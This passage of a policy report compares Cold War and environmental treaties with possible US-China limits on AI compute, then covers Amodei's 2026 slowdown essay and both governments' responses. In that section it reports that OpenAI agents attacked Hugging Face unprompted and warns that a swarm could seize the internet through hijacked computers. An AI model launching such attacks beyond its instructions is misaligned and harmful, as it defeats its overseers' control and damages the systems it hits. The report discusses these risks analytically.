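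The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a banned radar at Krasnoyarsk, but Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that this neither destroyed the treaty nor prevented the next one. This weakens Dodge and Hochberg's case for ruling out an AI agreement because of the Soviet record. Their worry remains, however, because a secret training run might change the balance in AI, whereas one radar could not have changed the nuclear balance.

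The INF Treaty applied worldwide but bound only two military powers, the United States and Russia. The United States left it in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile within the banned range. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built a large force of missiles in that range.

### Fifteen years of talks about troops

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973 and dealt with soldiers in central Europe. NATO wanted both alliances to reduce to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more soldiers there and at first wanted cuts of similar size on both sides, which would have preserved its lead.

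The Pact accepted the idea of a common ceiling in 1978, but the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. The figures below, rounded from the data they exchanged, show the dispute.

| | Ground troops in the area | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 790,000 | 90,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's count | 960,000 | 260,000 |

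The Pact's figures implied similar cuts for both alliances, while NATO's implied that the Pact would cut almost three times as much as NATO. This disagreement mattered a great deal, even though a common ceiling in principle makes starting counts less important because everyone ends at the same number. NATO could not trust a government to stop at 700,000 if the two disagreed about its starting count.

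Geography made the bargain harder. A Soviet division that went home would be several hundred kilometres from the German border and could return by road and rail, while an American division would have to come back across the Atlantic. Equal withdrawals would therefore have favoured the Soviet Union in a sudden crisis.

Neither side needed the talks to produce an agreement. Members of the US Congress had been trying to bring American troops home since before the talks began, and successive administrations could answer that it would be foolish to withdraw troops while negotiating over them. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

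### Equal armies and the flanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) followed in November 1990, less than two years later. Its negotiators counted heavy equipment, which is easier to see than soldiers, and covered everything from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. They succeeded partly because of this better design and partly because Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988 and accepted inspections and unequal reductions. By 1990, the governments of Eastern Europe also wanted Soviet troops to leave.

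| | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one country | Ceiling for each alliance on the flanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,900 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | None |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | None |

When the treaty was signed, NATO had about 25,000 tanks in the area and the eastern group about 33,000. Equal ceilings therefore required NATO to give up about 5,000 tanks and the eastern group about 13,000.

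The flank ceilings covered equipment in active units in the north and south, including Norway, Turkey and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and in the Caucasus. They were meant to keep the Soviet Union from stationing the forces it withdrew from Germany on the borders of Norway or Turkey. Aircraft and helicopters, which can cross such a zone within hours, had no regional ceilings.

Soviet commanders evaded the counting rules before they took effect. They moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, and transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence units, which they refused to count. After NATO governments delayed ratification, Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the coastal units and promised to destroy some of the equipment it had moved.

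Six months later the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its successor states divided its allowance. Russia received 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks. The flank zone had been designed when the Soviet Union's most important front was in Germany. It now covered about half of European Russia, including the border with the unstable Caucasus, and Russia could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units there. Russia asked for looser limits in 1993, went to war in Chechnya at the end of 1994, and was over the limits when they took full effect in November 1995.

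The parties revised the limits in May 1996, removing several Russian regions from the flank zone and giving Russia higher totals for the original area. The table includes equipment in storage.

| Russia's limit in the original flank zone | Before the revision | From May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 3,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,680 | 2,400 |

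The old totals still applied in the smaller remaining zone, so Norway and Turkey kept some of their protection. States nearer the fighting, such as Georgia and Azerbaijan, had more reason to object because their neighbour could now legally station almost three times as many armoured vehicles in the region.

The change in alliances damaged the treaty more than the flank limits did. Between 1999 and 2004 all the former Soviet allies in the Warsaw Pact joined NATO. The next table shows the total number of tanks the treaty allowed, assuming the western group used its full ceiling.

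| | NATO members | Warsaw Pact, later Russia alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1992, after the Soviet allowance was divided | 20,000 | 6,400 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2004 | 26,850 | 6,400 | 4.2 to 1 |

On paper, the treaty still balanced two groups of states, though one group no longer acted together. Most armies were by then far below their ceilings, so the actual ratio of forces differed from the ratio set by the limits. Russia could still fairly say that the treaty no longer measured the balance it was written to measure.

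A revised treaty signed in 1999 would have replaced the alliance totals with limits on each country and each territory. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023. In response, NATO members announced that they would suspend it.

### Stability or advantage?

Many scholars read the Cold War nuclear treaties as attempts to make war less likely. The theory comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that arms control should reduce the incentive to strike first. Under this theory, governments should limit weapons that can destroy the other side's missiles, limit defences that could weaken retaliation, and favour forces that can survive an attack.

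Cameron argues that American negotiators adopted this language in the 1980s and used it to shift the balance in their favour. His main case is START I, the 1991 treaty that cut strategic weapons. Its equal limit on heavy ICBMs shows how that could work. The treaty allowed each side 1,540 warheads on these missiles, but only the Soviet Union had them, and it had to give up half of them. Another rule counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it carried, which suited the country with more bombers.

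SALT I is a good test because its two parts support different conclusions. If stability had been the aim, limiting MIRVs should have come first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile silo. A hundred missiles with one warhead each can destroy 50 silos, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. With three warheads each, the same hundred missiles can destroy 150 silos, which gives the attacker an advantage in striking first. The Interim Agreement capped the number of launchers but did not limit MIRVs, so the number of warheads multiplied while the number of targets stayed the same. Schelling himself later recognised the problem.

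This is what we would expect if Cameron's argument is right. Kissinger's cable also supports the argument, since he praised the agreement for leaving every planned American programme alone. He also claimed that a ban on MIRVs was unobtainable. But the cable is not neutral evidence of motive, because Kissinger was answering Jackson, who thought the deal too generous, and so had good reason to stress what the United States had kept.

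The ABM Treaty fits the stability view better. It restricted each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each, which left both countries open to retaliation. The United States accepted these limits even though Kissinger believed it had the better interceptors. This concession was smaller than it looks, since according to Arms Control Wonk a nationwide defence was not politically possible in the United States anyway. Still, a government that sought only advantage would have had little reason to make the limits permanent.

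American officials also disagreed among themselves. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, wanted to preserve mutual vulnerability. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wanted to protect American leads in technology. SALT I served both aims, giving Smith and Rogers the treaty on defences and Laird the freedom to build MIRVs.

The American advantage in MIRVs also became less clear. By 1974 American officials feared that Soviet MIRVs on heavy missiles would threaten American ICBMs. Cameron thinks they exaggerated the threat, because in 1980 the United States had only 24 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, against 75 per cent for the Soviet Union, and far more of its warheads were hidden at sea. Even so, Soviet MIRVs became Washington's main complaint about the Soviet Union, although Washington had kept MIRVs out of the agreement.

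In an earlier essay, *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) put more weight on an interest the two powers shared. Both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and to preserve their own dominance, and the United States kept improving its arsenal partly to reassure allies who might otherwise have built their own. This is compatible with his later argument, because rivals can cooperate against outsiders and compete with each other in the same treaty. Washington and Beijing might, for example, agree to keep the most dangerous AI models from terrorists while disagreeing about chips.

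### Counting rules, movable forces and changing blocs

A ceiling on the number of chips would repeat the problem of counting launchers, because newer chips do more work. Counting operations per second would solve that problem, but better algorithms would still let each operation achieve more, as MIRVs let each launcher deliver more warheads. The side with the better algorithms would probably propose a limit on hardware alone, and the other side would probably resist it.

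Limits on forces in a region held best when the forces moved slowly or were banned worldwide. The CFE flank ceilings applied to tanks but not aircraft, and the INF negotiators gave up on a European limit because missiles moved out of Europe could return within a week. Compute is harder to confine than aircraft or missiles because a company can move its work to another data centre in minutes. A ceiling on Chinese compute in South-East Asia, for example, would do little if the same companies could rent chips in Norway. Washington's rule of November 2026 applies based on the user's parent company, wherever the chips are, so it avoids this problem as the worldwide INF ban did.

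The date of the first count also matters. Soviet forces moved equipment beyond the Urals before the CFE Treaty took effect, and companies could similarly ship chips to a country outside an agreement while diplomats were still discussing it. Setting the baseline at a date before the talks became public, and checking it against the sales records of the few firms that make advanced chips, would make this harder.

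An agreement between AI blocs would face the problem that ruined the CFE Treaty's totals, which is that countries change sides. It might face it sooner, since Kazakhstan already belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Suppose one bloc may hold 100 units of compute and the other 20, and a country with 5 units moves from the larger bloc to the smaller. If it takes its allowance with it, the totals become 95 and 25, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. If the allowance stays behind, the smaller bloc has to switch off 5 units elsewhere, so it has a reason to turn the country away. Negotiators could choose either rule, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which bloc it would hurt.

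## Studies of many agreements: when states accept unequal limits

Each of the naval and Cold War treaties had its own causes. Political scientists have compared dozens of agreements to find out which causes tend to recur. They have better evidence on how inspection affects the chances of a deal than on how the balance of power does.

### When the stronger side gives ground

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) examines when the stronger party to an arms agreement accepts a loss of relative power. The study, part of a doctoral thesis at Leiden and co-written with Jordan Becker, covers 29 agreements between European rivals from 1919 to 2015. These include limits on fleets and tanks, demilitarised islands, and ceasefires such as the Minsk agreements on Ukraine.

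Lippert predicted that the stronger side would make concessions if it was too short of money to keep up its advantage and also either expected a stable international order or thought the existing military balance was dangerously unstable. For each agreement, Lippert judged which of these three conditions held.

Of the 29 agreements, 22 left the balance unchanged and seven reduced the stronger side's advantage, though none made it the weaker side. The table, calculated from Lippert's list of cases, shows how often the stronger side gave up some of its advantage.

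| Condition | When it held | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side was short of money | 5 of 9 | 2 of 20 |
| It thought the balance dangerously unstable | 5 of 5 | 2 of 24 |
| It expected a stable international order | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Lippert's prediction was right in 23 cases, but guessing every time that an agreement would not change the balance would have been right in 22. Fear of the existing balance fits the record better than shortage of money does, since a rule that the stronger side makes concessions only when it has this fear would have been right in 27 cases. However, that rule comes from the same cases it explains, and the researchers knew what each state had signed when they judged what it feared.

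States also made concessions more readily when military forces not covered by the agreement still protected them. In 1935 Britain let Germany's navy grow from 14 to 35 per cent of the size of its own. Lippert suggests that Britain could accept this partly because it expected the French army to deter Germany. The Soviet Union accepted parity in tanks and gave up its intermediate-range missiles while keeping a large strategic nuclear arsenal. By the same reasoning, the United States might accept a smaller lead in the size of training runs if it kept its lead in chips.

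The study is less informative about why a weaker side accepts a lower limit. It counts the Washington Naval Treaty as a loss for Britain, which gave up having the largest navy in exchange for parity with the United States, but does not explain why Japan accepted a limit 60 per cent as high as theirs. A single ratio can also fail to show what a government expected to gain. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, as the Nixon administration did with the ABM Treaty.

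American AI companies are not short of money. If the European pattern holds, Washington would accept a freeze or an equal percentage cut much more readily than an equal ceiling, because the first two would preserve its lead. Even a signed agreement might still fail. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* counts about 30 such European agreements since the First World War and rates only about half of them as at least somewhat successful.

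### Whether rivals need to be equal

India and Pakistan have roughly equal nuclear forces and good economic reasons to stop competing, yet they have agreed on little beyond confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating through the Berlin and Cuban crises and the Vietnam War. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, tries to explain such differences by comparing pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949.

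The usual theory is that rivals accept limits once each trusts its own ability to retaliate. Bonin argues that the balance of forces matters only in combination with how hostile the rivals are and how similarly they think about nuclear weapons. China, for instance, promises never to use them first, while the United States has made no such promise. Bonin calls their relationship one of "dually reinforcing asymmetry" because both their forces and their doctrines differ.

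Bonin uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scoring each pair of rivals from 0 to 1 on each condition and looking for combinations of conditions that accompany agreement. A combination's score is the lowest score among its conditions. If two rivals scored 0.9 for balanced forces and 0.2 for similar doctrine, they would score 0.2 for the combination. An average of 0.55 would hide the near absence of similar doctrine. The method suits questions with few cases and several causes, but changing one or two scores can change the result.

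LaMar (2017), in *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations*, addresses a related dispute over whether equal or unequal power helps negotiators succeed. LaMar compares the Cuban Missile Crisis with the INF Treaty and favours the theory that inequality helps, amended to account for nuclear weapons. Both cases ended in a bargain, so they cannot show whether the same balance of power was also present when talks failed.

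Neither study supports the idea that China must match American compute before the two countries can agree. Bonin's work suggests a different obstacle, which is that the two governments may disagree about what AI is for. One may expect it to decide a war, while the other sees it mainly as a source of economic growth.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to spend less, when joint cuts could keep the same military balance at a lower cost. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

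They answer that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors may also discover where its forces are weak, how to attack a base or who guards its leader. A deal must therefore let inspectors see enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting government would rather break the deal and use what it has learned (the security requirement).

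A simplified example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 0. A country that cheats without being caught gets 40, and one that is caught ends up in a race. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, honesty pays when

10 ≥ 40(1 − p),

so *p* must be at least 75 per cent. Suppose also that inspections this thorough give the inspecting government information worth *hp* in a conflict, where *h* measures how much the other country has to hide. The inspecting government will keep to the deal only if

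hp ≤ 10.

Let *h* be 8 for an open country, whose press and companies already reveal a lot, and 20 for a closed one.

| Country under inspection | Least inspection that deters cheating | Most inspection that is safe | Can there be a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 75 per cent | 100 per cent | Yes |
| Closed | 75 per cent | 50 per cent | No |
| Closed, with instruments that reveal less (h = 12) | 75 per cent | 83 per cent | Yes |
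| Closed, with a smaller prize for cheating (20 instead of 40) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Only just |

In the second row, the closed country refuses inspections even if it does not intend to cheat. If satellites alone could catch three-quarters of violations, neither country would need inspectors, and the closed one could sign.

In the full model, two states bargain repeatedly over a dispute and one of them can arm. If inspections reveal nothing except whether that state is arming, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Perfect inspection would expose cheating at once, so the other state would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

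Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

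Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few war supplies it had left. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The INF talks succeeded after negotiators reduced what inspectors would learn. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

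In an AI agreement, the United States might have more to hide than China because American labs have more advanced methods. This could be true even though China is the more closed society and inspectors in its data centres might learn about military or police work there. If Chinese inspectors learned a technique that let Chinese labs do four times as much with each chip, the Institute for Progress's formula implies that the American lead would shrink by 6.5 months. A meter that recorded how much compute a training run used, but not the code, could serve the same purpose as the INF sensor if both sides trusted it.

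Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. A low compute ceiling would need close inspection for the same reason. But some chips would still be legal, so inspectors could not treat every chip they found as a violation, as they could with missiles banned under the INF Treaty.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

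Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked which technologies make this conflict worst. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and divided some by period, giving 29 cases. For each case, they judged how easily an observer could tell military from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy used the technology. The difficulty of telling the uses apart affects how closely inspectors must look, while the extent of use affects what else they are likely to see.

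| | Military use easy to identify | Military use hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 cases: long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites. Agreements on both | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements on some, often with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with few or restricted inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, later space technology. One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

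Space technology moved from the best position for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned such weapons, had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about other American systems.

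Another of their cases shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later. Two papers co-written by Vaynman explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets on open launch pads. The superpowers had also become more equal by then.

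Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the worst group. Military and civilian systems may differ only in code that an inspector cannot see from outside, and both governments will use AI so widely that showing the code could reveal many other secrets. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they develop, though other states could then respond only after a state had broken the rules.

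Their pessimism applies less to chips. They excluded components such as microprocessors from the comparison, so none of their 29 cases resembles a chip cap. A cap on total chips would not require inspectors to distinguish a military model from a civilian one. A limit on large training runs would still require them to distinguish training from serving customers, and a limit on military AI would require much more.

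However, broad limits also restrict harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a possible ban on all motor vehicles between the wars, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones but might have done too much damage to the civilian economy. Negotiators face the same choice with compute, because a cap that ignores how people use the chips is easier to verify but stops more ordinary business.

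### Delay for Montreal, exemption for Kyoto

Environmental treaties show how countries react to unequal obligations when security isn't the main concern. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of these substances got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay for these countries' switch to alternatives, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with minor exceptions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

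The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 but set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. Five months before the final negotiations, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound industrial countries without also giving developing countries specific commitments over the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

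The Senate's resolution suggests that the difference between delay and exemption was decisive. Under the Montreal Protocol, an American company could see when its Chinese competitors would have to stop. But the Senate demanded commitments over the same period, so a ten-year delay for China might not have satisfied it either.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), puts more weight on incentives and enforcement. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, so the country had good reason to act whatever others did. Under Kyoto, each country stood to gain much less from its own cuts.

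Montreal also barred its members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Companies therefore could not escape the limits by moving production to a non-member and exporting to members from there, and each new member left non-members with fewer countries to trade with. The fund covered developing countries' extra costs. Kyoto had no comparable trade penalty. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess plus a further 30 per cent in the next period, but it could negotiate an easier target for that period or leave. If Barrett is right, giving China a target would have answered the Senate's complaint without making the treaty much easier to enforce.

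Kyoto did offer Russia an offset. It set Russia's limit at its 1990 emissions, even though the country's economy and emissions had since collapsed, and Russia could sell the unused allowances. Russia ratified in 2004, which brought the treaty into force, but it did not have to cut its emissions.

An agreement on compute could borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by allowing only members to buy advanced chips. Most countries would then want to join, as long as they depended on TSMC and its suppliers. For China, the reward for joining could be renewed access to these chips, and the penalty for leaving could be losing it again. That leverage would disappear once China made enough good chips of its own.

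The comparison does not hold where security is at stake. Americans gain when China stops using CFCs, but Washington may see any improvement in Chinese AI as a loss. Money or chips given to China in return for a lower compute ceiling might also help its armed forces, whereas paying to convert its refrigerator factories did not.

Cheating is also a less urgent problem in an environmental treaty than it would be in an AI treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, which they had detected from air samples without inspecting any factories. The following year, other scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell and the protocol survived. But if a secret AI programme went unnoticed for six years, the state running it could overtake its rival long before anyone found out.

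### The conditions for acceptance

Rivals are more likely to accept a limit when continuing without one would endanger them both. In Lippert's sample, the stronger side made concessions every time it thought the existing balance was dangerously unstable, and the Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles after American ones could reach its territory in minutes. Rivals can be equally vulnerable without having equal forces. Japan accepted a smaller navy, while India and Pakistan have had rough parity without much arms control. Vaynman and Volpe report that many scholars consider parity essential and that China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it catches up. If so, Beijing may treat equality as a condition for agreement, even though other rivals have reached agreements without it.

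Offsets have helped when they addressed the specific disadvantage a limit created. The freeze on Pacific bases made a smaller fleet safer for Japan, and the Montreal fund paid for equipment that developing countries would otherwise have had to buy themselves. But an offset can also persuade a state to sign without restraining it, as Russia's Kyoto allowances did. Nor are offsets always necessary. At Vladivostok, the Soviet Union accepted equal missile limits without compensation for American aircraft near its borders.

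A government that expects to fall behind has a good reason to accept a ratio that leaves it second. Japan in 1921 feared that it would lose a building race, and in 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers because the Soviet Union was adding them and it was not. Expected decline can also make a state more dangerous, as it did when Japan faced American rearmament in 1941. In AI, the current gap in chip production gives China more reason than the United States to want an early freeze, though perhaps only a short one. The United States does not expect to lose its lead in compute soon, so its reason for signing would have to be the danger of the race.

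The case that easy inspection helps states reach agreement is the strongest of the five, because it rests on failed talks as well as successful ones. States could agree to limit missiles once they could check compliance without exposing too much else. They could not do this for anti-satellite weapons, and those talks failed. Even so, easy inspection does not make a treaty last. Japan left the naval treaties although battleships were easy to count, and Russia left the CFE Treaty, which had an elaborate inspection system. States also do not always insist on inspection. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention without a reliable way to verify it.

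Domestic approval matters most where a legislature can block a treaty. A formal US treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can defeat one even if every senator votes. Through its votes on SALT I and Kyoto, the Senate told negotiators in advance that it would not accept certain kinds of inequality. Even so, both sides largely observed SALT II's limits until 1986, although the Senate never approved it. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can even make arms control possible.

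### The negotiations missing from the samples

Lippert's study includes only agreements that states signed, so it leaves out the disarmament conference of 1932–1934 and the fifteen years of talks on troops in central Europe. Both could show what happens when a stronger side refuses to concede. The study also excludes unilateral cuts, such as those Gorbachev announced in 1988.

These omissions could change the findings. In the signed agreements, stronger sides gave ground in 5 of 9 cases (56 per cent) when they were short of money, and in 10 per cent of cases when they had enough. If stronger sides that were short of money also refused to give ground in 20 failed negotiations, their true rate would be 5 in 29, or 17 per cent, which is not much higher than 10 per cent. Failed talks involving richer states would lower the 10 per cent figure too, so without a count of failed talks for both groups,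 nobody can tell whether the study overstates or understates the effect of money.

The two studies of inspection are less biased towards agreements that were reached, because Coe and Vaynman compare failed talks with later ones that succeeded, and Vaynman and Volpe start from a list of technologies instead of a list of treaties. Neither can fully account for governments that never began to talk. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the details of enforcement matter only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. A government that expects to win a race, or thinks that asking for talks would look weak, may never get far enough for inspection to become an obstacle.

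## What governments have said and what agreements have been proposed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but they had announced no limit on compute. Two American research groups have proposed agreements that would restrict AI development much further. Public statements by the two governments suggest that each would object to parts of both proposals.

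Governments' public statements are an imperfect guide to what they would accept. In 1921 Japan's navy said it needed 70 per cent of American naval strength, but Japan then signed a treaty that allowed it 60 per cent. A government that publicly refuses to slow AI development may be holding out for better terms, though the refusal also makes it harder to give way later because opponents at home can quote it. Draft agreements are more detailed, but they show only what their drafters consider acceptable.

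### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that provoked an argument in both capitals. It gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

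The essay proposes three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

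In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

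The restrictions on China would make it possible to slow down without losing the American lead. A slowdown of a year or two is longer than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI found, but close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter restrictions might secure. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of this lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

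According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Amodei would seek China's cooperation in four stages. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the last is a full pause. The third is a speed limit, modelled on the SALT agreements, on AI systems that build better AI systems. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

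Like a cap on both countries' compute, a shared speed limit would lengthen the American lead, measured in months, because China would take longer to cross the same gap in capability.

The New Indian Express also applies a two-player race model developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and the players' uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. The article sees the last of these in Amodei's essay.

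According to the article, the follower in this model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The article therefore criticises the essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. That criticism of the essay's balance is fair, but chip controls could still help by slowing a follower that wants to sprint and giving it more time to change its mind.

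### How Beijing replied

Chinese officials and state media responded to the AI executive's essay within two days. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Stan, the Commerce Ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI technology. Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

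*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, said the essay appeared to be about global security but was full of provisions to contain China, and called it a Cold War playbook. It also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

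Xiang's description of Amodei's plan is accurate. Under the plan, China would eventually join a slowdown, but every restriction that puts it behind would remain. When Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922, it got a freeze on American bases in return. The accounts of the plan mention no comparable offset for China. China would benefit from a safer American AI industry, but it would get that benefit without signing anything.

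None of the Chinese replies rejected the idea of limiting AI. Guo said that all parties should work together, which leaves room for talks. The day before, Chen Yixin, a top security official, had published his own warning about AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes him as calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage its security risks. But Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, whereas Amodei fears that nobody will be able to control the most advanced AI. If Chinese leaders mainly fear American control of AI, they have less reason to accept a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead.

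### Why Trump refused to slow down

President Trump also opposed slowing AI development. Castillo and Chan report that he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later, he called efforts to slow it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times.

He objected to a slowdown that would let China pull ahead. We can't infer from this whether he would refuse a freeze that also bound China and preserved the American lead. Such a freeze would hold back China's growth, and he could present it at home as a victory.

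The slogan about winning is a bigger obstacle. A government that expects the winner to take everything will care much more about relative gains and see even a small Chinese gain as a threat. The New Indian Express makes the same point about the KU Leuven model, in which a larger prize for the winner leaves fewer agreements that both players could rationally accept. The newspaper quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

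Trump has accepted other kinds of oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with American AI companies, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. The accord did not require any company to train smaller models or buy fewer chips.

### What the two governments accepted

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States then announced a series of talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The U.S. government called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

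In November the two governments reached an understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The effect of the newer understanding depends on which decisions count as major. An autonomous boat that rams another vessel could start a crisis even if no one had made a decision that either navy would call major.

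| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who gives up most |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September | Neither gives up any compute |
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed in September | Neither |
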